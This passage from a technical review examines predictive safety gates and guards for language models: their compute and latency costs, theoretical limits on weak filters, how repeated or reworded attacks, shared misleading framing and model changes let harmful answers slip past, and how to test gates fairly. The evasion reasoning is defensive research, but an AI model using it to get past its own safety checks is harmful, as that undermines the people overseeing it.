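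Cai and colleagues measured the delays for the input guard and the draft gate on an A100. The other delays are calculated from Kavumba and colleagues' speeds on H100s, and the operation counts come from the rule of thumb. The row for Answer-Then-Check assumes that a large model would write as many extra tokens as Qwen2.5-7B did. Faster serving software would shorten the delays of 36 and 50 seconds considerably, but both would still be long compared with the others.

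The draft gate uses the most computing in this comparison and does not have the shortest delay. Its advantage over the probe, ProbGuard and StreamGuard is that the target never starts on a blocked request. This saves at most 98 trillion operations, about as many as the check itself uses. With 20 drafts and no reuse of stored results, the gate would therefore use less computing than having no check only if it blocked nearly every request. A probe would be better for an operator mainly concerned with computing, if the target's hidden states are accessible.

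### Running the check while the model answers

An operator can avoid most of the delay by starting the target and the check at the same time and holding back the answer until the check finishes. *DOUBTPROBE* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence that works this way, although it is an input check rather than a predictive gate. A model summarises the request, rewrites it from the summary alone and looks for content that has disappeared. If the check finishes first and finds a problem, the system stops the target and sends a refusal.

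The same arrangement would suit a draft gate, which also needs only the prompt. Run in sequence, a gate that takes d and a target that takes g deliver an answer after d + g. Run in parallel, they deliver it after whichever of the two is longer. The price is some wasted work on blocked requests, because the target runs for a time d before the system stops it. When g is longer than d, the average cost is:

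d + (1 − q)g + qd

If a gate takes 1 second, an answer takes 10 seconds and the gate blocks 2% of requests, running the gate and the model in parallel raises the average computing time per request from 10.80 to 10.82 seconds. Users whose requests pass get the full answer after 10 seconds instead of 11. Saving that second takes only 0.2% more computing, so waiting for the gate makes little sense on a service that blocks few requests and has spare processors. If the model is an agent, the system must hold back its actions as well as its text until the gate decides.

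The user still cannot see the first word until the check finishes. But the target model generates text during the check, so everything it has generated by then appears immediately.

Yin and colleagues measured how much several defences slowed Qwen2.5-72B. DoubtProbe added 5.0% to the undefended model's response time, and three versions of Llama Guard added between 33% and 50%. SmoothLLM, which runs the model on several altered copies of the prompt, took about 14 times as long as the undefended model.

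These figures are a rough guide at best. Yin and colleagues timed five harmless and five harmful prompts three times each, so a difference of a few per cent could be chance. They measured harmless and harmful requests separately but give one combined figure for each defence, which hides any time saved when blocking a harmful request early shortens the response. They ran the Llama Guard models through an outside company's interface and everything else on their own server, so the comparison between Llama Guard and DoubtProbe may reflect network delays as much as the methods.

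The 5% figure also doesn't measure the extra computing. DoubtProbe makes four calls to a 72-billion-parameter model for each request. For a 200-token prompt with a 100-token summary, these calls process about 1,500 tokens, not counting the instructions. The target model processes 700 tokens to read the same prompt and write a 500-token answer, so the defence uses about twice as much computing as the answer. In the experiment, the server handled one request at a time and had spare capacity. On a busy server, the extra calls would use capacity that other users' requests need, and everyone would wait longer.

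### A cheap check before a costly one

Most requests are easy to classify, so an operator can run a cheap check on everything and send only the suspicious cases to an expensive one. If the cheap check costs c and passes on a share e of requests, the average cost of checking is c + ed. The break-even rule for a draft gate then becomes:

c + ed < qg + j

If a probe takes almost no time, and the drafts and the output guard take 1 and 0.4 seconds as before, combining the probe with the drafts uses less computing time than the output guard whenever the probe passes on fewer than 40% of requests for drafting. This holds even if the gate never blocks anything. Requests that the probe doesn't pass on also avoid the one-second delay.

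Running the draft gate only on requests that the probe flags saves computing, but it misses more attacks because the draft gate never checks those the probe lets through. Suppose 100 of 100,000 requests are harmful, and the probe flags 95 of them and 10% of the harmless requests. The draft gate then blocks 90% of the flagged harmful requests and 2% of the flagged harmless ones. The combined system stops about 86 of the 100 harmful requests, compared with 90 for the draft gate alone. But it wrongly blocks only about 200 harmless requests instead of about 2,000, and it runs the draft gate on about 10% of the traffic.

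This example assumes that the two checks make unrelated errors. If both react to the same alarming words, the draft gate will reject more than 2% of the harmless requests that the probe has flagged, so more harmless requests will be blocked.

Huang and colleagues mention two designs that fit this approach. McKenzie and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, use probes on hidden states as a first filter for monitors that need more computing. Oldfield and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, start with a simple linear probe and add further terms, so that an operator can choose how much computing to use on a check.

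A first check that uses only the prompt, as in the adaptive variant of Answer-Then-Check, can miss disguised requests, and a probe that mostly detects upcoming refusals can miss attacks that are about to succeed. The first check therefore needs a low threshold, even if it then sends many harmless requests to the slower second check. In the example, lowering the threshold until the probe flags 20% of requests instead of 10% would add an average of 0.1 seconds of work per request.

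## How predictive gates fail against adversarial prompts

An attacker can raise a gate's miss rate, which the examples so far treat as fixed, by looking for prompts where the prediction and the real answer differ. The predictor may be too weak to follow the request, or the model may give the harmful answer only occasionally. The same text may mislead both the model and the gate. The target model and the attacks may also have changed since the developer trained the gate.

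### When the predictor is weaker than the target

A strong model can understand requests that a weak one can't, such as encrypted requests that a tiny draft model can't decode. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that in some cases no weaker filter can overcome this limitation.

The main theorem applies to any sufficiently varied source of harmless prompts. For each such source, there is a language model and a second source of prompts that make this model answer harmfully, and no filter that runs much faster than the model can tell the two kinds of prompt apart. The filter's developers may query the model as often as they like during training, but the filter can't use the model's weights when it runs. The filter must also accept most harmless prompts, since it could otherwise stop every harmful prompt by blocking everything.

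The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These are locked messages that take a set amount of computing to open, however many processors work on them. The classic version, from 1996, requires the solver to calculate

r^(2^t) mod n

which means squaring the number r, keeping the remainder after division by n, and repeating this t times. The maker of the puzzle knows the two prime numbers whose product is n and can use them to take a shortcut. Everyone else, as far as anyone knows, has to do the squarings one after another. If t is a billion, the solver needs a billion steps and the maker a few thousand. In the proof, the model has time to open the puzzle and find the harmful instruction inside, while the filter can't even detect that there is one.

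Further theorems cover stronger filters, in situations that favour the attacker more:

| What the filter checks | Assumption | Filters ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt | Time-lock puzzles exist | Those much faster than the model |
| The prompt, when attacker and model share a secret key | One-way functions exist (easy to compute, hard to reverse) | All efficient filters |
| The prompt, when the model has a public key | Public-key encryption exists | All efficient filters |
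| The prompt and the finished answer | Time-lock puzzles exist | All efficient filters, even those that run longer than the model |

"Efficient" here has its meaning from complexity theory: the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.

These theorems prove only that such a model exists, which is a much weaker claim than that every model is like this. Ball and colleagues build a model for the purpose that searches its input for puzzles and follows what it finds. For the last row, they also choose the definition of harm. They concede that the model's behaviour may be contrived, but argue that contrived weaknesses have mattered before. In 2016, an attacker stole over $60 million through a flaw in Ethereum smart contracts that had once looked like a theoretical edge case.

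The theorems show that no prompt filter that uses little compute can be guaranteed to protect every model it is attached to. They leave open whether a filter can work well for a particular model against the attacks it actually meets. The main theorem doesn't apply to filters as strong as the model, and none of the theorems covers filters that can read the model's internals. The theorems about prompts also don't cover a service that accepts only a short list of requests, because its harmless prompts are not varied enough.

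### How far the theorems apply to each gate

The draft gate fits the main theorem best. By the earlier estimate, writing and judging 20 drafts takes about as much arithmetic as a 70-billion-parameter model uses to answer, but this doesn't make the gate as strong as the target model. A time-lock puzzle needs one long chain of steps, and the gate splits its work into many short, separate jobs, so more drafts don't help if no single draft gets far enough.

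StreamGuard and ProbGuard are also smaller than many of the models they might protect, but they start by reading the opening of the target model's answer, when the target has already partly interpreted the request. If the opening states in plain words what will follow, a weak guard can interpret it.

In Answer-Then-Check, the target model checks itself, so the checker is as capable as the target. The model may still put less effort into the preview than into the full answer, because one to five sentences leave less room for working something out, and a one-word forecast leaves almost none.

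The theorems don't cover probes, because probes read the model's internals, but probes can still fail. The hidden state at the end of the prompt can contain only what the model has computed so far, and a model that reasons at length may not infer the meaning of a disguised request until much later.

An operator can also use a predictor as strong as the model it guards, as Chen and colleagues did when they used Qwen3-Max to check a GPT-4o agent. Ball and colleagues, replying to an early version of the guardrail that Bengio and colleagues propose, ask why anyone would still use the untrusted system if a trustworthy predictor were equally capable. One possible answer is that a system that only estimates probabilities may be a poor substitute for one that carries out tasks.

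### When the harmful answer is rare

Even a perfect predictor of the target's behaviour can miss a harmful answer by chance. Suppose a prompt gets a harmful answer 1% of the time, and the gate draws 20 independent drafts from the same distribution as the target's answers. All 20 drafts will be harmless in 0.99²⁰ ≈ 82% of checks. Someone who gets 100 answers to this prompt has a 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63% chance of at least one harmful answer.

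A stricter vote helps little. If a single unsafe draft is enough to block the request, each attempt has an 82% chance of passing the gate and, if it passes, a 1% chance of producing a harmful answer. A hundred attempts then have a 56% chance of producing at least one harmful answer, compared with 63% under Cai and colleagues' rule, which requires four unsafe drafts to block a request. Even under the stricter rule, the gate would need 299 drafts to catch such a prompt 95% of the time in one check.

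The calculation assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, but the chance varies from request to request. An average success rate of 1% could mean that every request has a 1% chance on each attempt, in which case 100 attempts succeed on 63% of requests. It could also mean that one request in a hundred always succeeds and the rest never do, in which case 100 attempts succeed on only 1% of requests, the same as a single attempt.

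Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, model this variation with a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for probabilities. (This is a different group from the one behind ERPO.) For a large number of attempts N, the share of requests on which an attack succeeds at least once is then approximately

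1 − K / N^α

The constants K and α depend on the attack, the target and the judge. When α is smaller, more requests have a success probability close to zero, and repeating the attack raises its success rate more slowly. In one of their simulated cases, α is 0.4 and the first attempt succeeds on 9% of requests on average. The formula gives a success rate of 73% after 100 attempts and 89% after 1,000. With each tenfold increase in attempts, about 40% of the requests on which the attack had not yet succeeded remain unsuccessful. If every request had the same 9% chance of success per attempt, 100 attempts would succeed on almost all of them.

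With data from 100 attempts per request, Feng and colleagues predicted the success rate after 1,000 attempts with an average error of less than two percentage points. They also found that ranking attacks by their success on single attempts can be misleading. Against GPT-4.1-mini, an attack that makes small random changes to the text did worse than a more elaborate one on the first attempt but overtook it by the fifteenth. Similarly, a gate that outperforms another on single attempts may do worse against a persistent attacker.

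Developers can measure how often a model gives rare harmful answers without drawing tens of thousands of samples. Angell and colleagues sample from an altered version of the target model that gives harmful answers more often, then correct for the alteration by weighting each answer. A harmful answer that is ten times as likely from the altered version as from the real one counts as a tenth of an answer. This method took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling, and about 500 were enough to measure a risk of one in 10,000. That is far too many to draw for every request, but a developer could use the method to test a gate or to label the gate's training data.

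### Limits on attempts and fixed seeds

The simplest defense against repeated attempts is to limit them. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, lowering the limit from 100 attempts to ten reduces the attacker's overall chance from 63% to just under 10%.

A gate can also make such limits more effective, because it will sometimes catch an attacker who keeps trying. Under the one-vote rule, the prompt in the example fails the check 18% of the time. If the operator suspends an account after its third block, the attacker has only about a 12% chance of getting a harmful answer before the suspension, even with no other limit on attempts.

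Both limits work only if the operator can tell that the attempts belong together. Attackers can spread them over several accounts, and harmless users also repeat requests when they don't like an answer. A harmless prompt that gets an unsafe label on 1% of drafts would trigger the suspension as quickly as the attack, so the operator would need a way to review suspensions.

Another reply is to remove the randomness. A sampling seed is the number from which software generates its random draws. If the system always uses the same seed for the same prompt, the target should give the same answer every time, so asking 100 times is no different from asking once. Greedy decoding has the same effect. In practice, the answers may still vary. Feng and colleagues point out that language models in real services are not fully deterministic.

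A fixed seed also doesn't protect against rewording. A hundred different wordings are a hundred new draws, and if each has a 1% chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of getting at least one is 63% again. The chance may not stay at 1%, since Angell and colleagues found that rewriting a request, even without trying to attack the model, can change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. Fixed seeds therefore stop only exact repetition, and they keep ordinary users from asking for a different answer.

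### When the same text misleads the model and its check

The model that produces a preview or self-forecast is the same one the attacker is trying to mislead. A false story that leads the model to treat a request as legitimate may also lead it to predict a harmless answer, as happened with the preview about the "old container". A probe that tracks the model's plan has a similar weakness, because the probe's score falls when the model becomes more likely to answer.

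A separate judge reduces this problem but does not remove it. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar tested whether a detector's score helps predict which prompts a particular model will refuse, after controlling for whether the prompt is harmful and how many other models refuse it. An increase of one standard deviation in the score from Llama Guard 3, which has no access to the model, multiplied the odds of a refusal by 1.9. The same increase in the score from Latent Guard, which read the model's own hidden states at the end of the user's text, multiplied the odds by only 1.4.

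Llama Guard can't be reading the model's decision. The researchers' explanation is that some prompts provoke refusal more strongly than others, and that the number of models that refuse is only a rough measure of this. Wording that makes a request look less alarming will therefore tend to lower both the guard's score and the model's inclination to refuse.

A judge that reads only the draft or answer would not be exposed to the attacker's framing in the prompt, but it would also lose context that it sometimes needs. For example, a list of cleaning products that should never be mixed is either sensible advice or a harmful answer, depending on the question.

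### When the target or the attacks change

Developers train a gate on the prompts and models available at the time. ForeSight lost accuracy on unfamiliar benchmarks, which suggests that new kinds of prompt can make a trained predictor less accurate even when nobody designed them to evade it.

Changing the target model can be just as serious. Kavumba and colleagues point out that guards that read hidden states depend on one architecture and one checkpoint (a saved version of a model). After an update, the same numbers in the hidden state may mean something else. A guard that reads text will still run, but it keeps predicting what the models that wrote its training continuations would say. Replacing the guard's own base model, however, is fairly easy. Kavumba and colleagues reused their training data for a guard built on Gemma 3, which missed only 3.5% of the harmful answers in their timing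 test.

The draft gate has no trained predictor, but its protection also depends on the target model, because attackers write their prompts for that model. Cai and colleagues found that attacks about violence written for Llama-3-70B and Phi-3-medium transferred to the two most susceptible draft models at rates of 0.70 to 0.90. Similar attacks written for Qwen1.5-72B often transferred to the same draft models at rates below 0.20. An operator who switched from Llama to Qwen and left the gate unchanged could lose much of the gate's protection without any visible sign.

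### What the attack tests show

The strongest evidence about a gate would come from adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence. Cai and colleagues discuss such an attack on their gate but did not run one. The attacker would need a prompt that gets a harmful answer from the target and a harmless-looking one from the draft model. They argue that such a prompt is hard to find because optimisation programs such as GCG work with tokens, and the two models divide text into different tokens, so the attacker could use only those that both models share. They add that the gate performed well with draft models whose vocabularies differ from the targets', so an operator can choose such a pair.

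The vocabulary argument alone is a weak basis for calling the gate robust, because it covers only searches that need the draft and target models to share a vocabulary. In Cai and colleagues' own study, AutoDAN and PAIR rework the wording of a prompt, which doesn't require a shared vocabulary. Prompts that work on the target but not on the draft may not be rare either, since some AutoDAN prompts hardly transferred to the small models even though nobody had designed them that way. The gate does make attacks harder in one way, by counting a draft model's refusal as a warning sign.

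Researchers have run only fixed tests on most of the other gates. The main experiments on ForeSight and StreamGuard used existing collections of prompts or answers, and Gondil's study of self-forecasts included no jailbreaks. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar explicitly left out attacks that manipulate hidden states to evade a monitor.

Four of Cao and colleagues' attack programs adjusted each prompt according to the defended model's answers. The table gives attack success rates for Llama-3.1-8B, as judged by Llama Guard 3. The prompts in the first row were written against GPT-4o-mini, and those in the other rows against the model under test.

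| Attack | No defence | Answer-Then-Check | With reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR, fixed prompts | 64.9% | 10.2% | 1.3% |
| PAIR | 73.8% | 30.4% | 3.2% |
| TAP | 57.5% | 15.0% | 0.3% |
| ReNeLLM | 33.9% | 11.8% | 0.3% |
| GPTFuzzer | 86.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |

The first two rows use the same attack program, PAIR. Against the basic version of Answer-Then-Check, prompts that PAIR had adjusted to the model succeeded three times as often as fixed ones. The difference was small for the undefended model. A test with only fixed prompts would therefore have greatly overstated the strength of the defence. The version trained with reinforcement learning resisted all four programs well. Cao and colleagues had not added TAP or ReNeLLM attacks to the training data, so the defence was not simply recognising familiar prompts.

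But all four programs are older than Answer-Then-Check. They respond to the model's answers but were not designed to defeat a preview or a safety analysis, so an attacker who knows how the defence works might do better. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues found in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) that defences that look nearly perfect against fixed attacks mostly fail against well-resourced attackers who adapt to them.

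An older experiment found a large difference even for a trivial rule. Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan (2024), in *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem*, trained three small models never to write the word "purple". After training that included attack strings, the models avoided the word in every test with new strings written for an earlier version, but in at most 8.7% of tests with strings written for the newly trained models. A separate defence that paraphrased each prompt was almost perfect until the researchers adapted the attack to the paraphrasing.

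### A fair test

In a fair test, the attackers should know how the gate works, including its draft model, judge and threshold. Nasr and colleagues take this standard from computer security, where it ensures that a defence does not depend on secrecy. The attackers should include people as well as programs, and they should attack the complete system, so that a prompt counts as a success only if it passes the gate and then gets a harmful answer. The results should show how the success rate rises with the number of attempts, for example after 1, 10 and 100.

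Before the attacks begin, the testers should use a separate set of harmless prompts to choose each gate's threshold, so that all the gates have the same false positive rate, say 1%. Comparing the gates with a simple text classifier at the same rate would show whether predicting the answer improves detection.

The harmless prompts also have to be harder to classify than everyday questions, so the set should include questions that only sound dangerous, harmless requests in the style of a jailbreak, and pairs of harmful and harmless prompts on the same topic. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar cite a 2026 study by Schwarz in which probes had to separate such pairs. The probes scored a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one only 59% to 69% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

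Evaluations should measure harm in the final answer, so that a correct refusal never counts as a failure of the gate. The judge should be different from any model used to build the gate and should assess the answer alongside the plain request behind the attack. The choice of judge can change the result a lot. In Cao and colleagues' test of PAIR against the basic Answer-Then-Check model, Llama Guard 3 classified 30.4% of the attacks as successful, while HarmBench's classifier put the figure at 9.9% for the same answers. Having people check a sample of the answers would help settle such differences.

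If none of 100 independent attacks against a gate succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. This bound applies only to attacks like those in the test.

### Adding an output guard

In the example of the prompt with a 1% risk, the gate's drafts usually miss the harmful answer, but an output guard checks every answer the target actually gives. If the guard catches 90% of the harmful ones, the risk per attempt falls to 0.1%, and the chance of at least one harmful answer getting through in 100 attempts falls from 63% to just under 10%. This assumes that the guard's misses are random. If it misses every harmful answer to this prompt, the chance stays at 63%.

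Kim and colleagues' experiment shows, in a simple case, why checking the output is useful. Training and prompt filtering both failed to suppress the word "purple", but a program that blocks any answer containing the word can't fail. This works only because the rule is exact. For real harms, an output guard is no better than its definition of harm and its ability to recognise harm.

How much the combination adds depends on how often the two checks fail together. Among attacks that the target would answer harmfully, let the gate miss a share m₁ and the guard a share m₂, and let ρ be the correlation between their misses. The share that gets past both is:

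m₁m₂ + ρ × √(m₁(1 − m₁) × m₂(1 − m₂))

Suppose the gate misses 20% of these attacks and the guard misses 10%. If their misses are unrelated, 2% of the attacks get past both. If the correlation between their misses is ρ = 0.5, 8% do. At the highest possible correlation, about 0.67, the gate catches nothing that the guard misses, so 10% get through, the same as with the guard alone. The gate could then still save computing, but it would not make the system safer.

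Using both checks can also block more harmless requests. If each wrongly blocks 2% of them, the two together block almost 4% when their errors are unrelated and 2% when they are identical.

A draft gate and an output guard are most likely to make the same errors when they share a model. Llama Guard 2 judges the drafts in Cai and colleagues' gate. If it were also the output guard, it would read the same attack prompt twice, once with the draft and once with the answer. Two different guards may also fail together, since both tend to react to how alarming a request sounds. It would be better to pair a draft gate with an output guard from another developer, trained on different data, or with one that reads the answer without the prompt.

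An operator can measure how often the gate and the guard fail together by running both on a set of successful attacks. If the guard misses 10% of all harmful answers but 40% of those whose prompts passed the gate, the two tend to miss the same attacks. The test should also include adaptive attacks, because an attacker who knows about both checks will look for prompts that pass both. Checks whose errors seem unrelated on a fixed set of attacks may fail together far more often against such an attacker.
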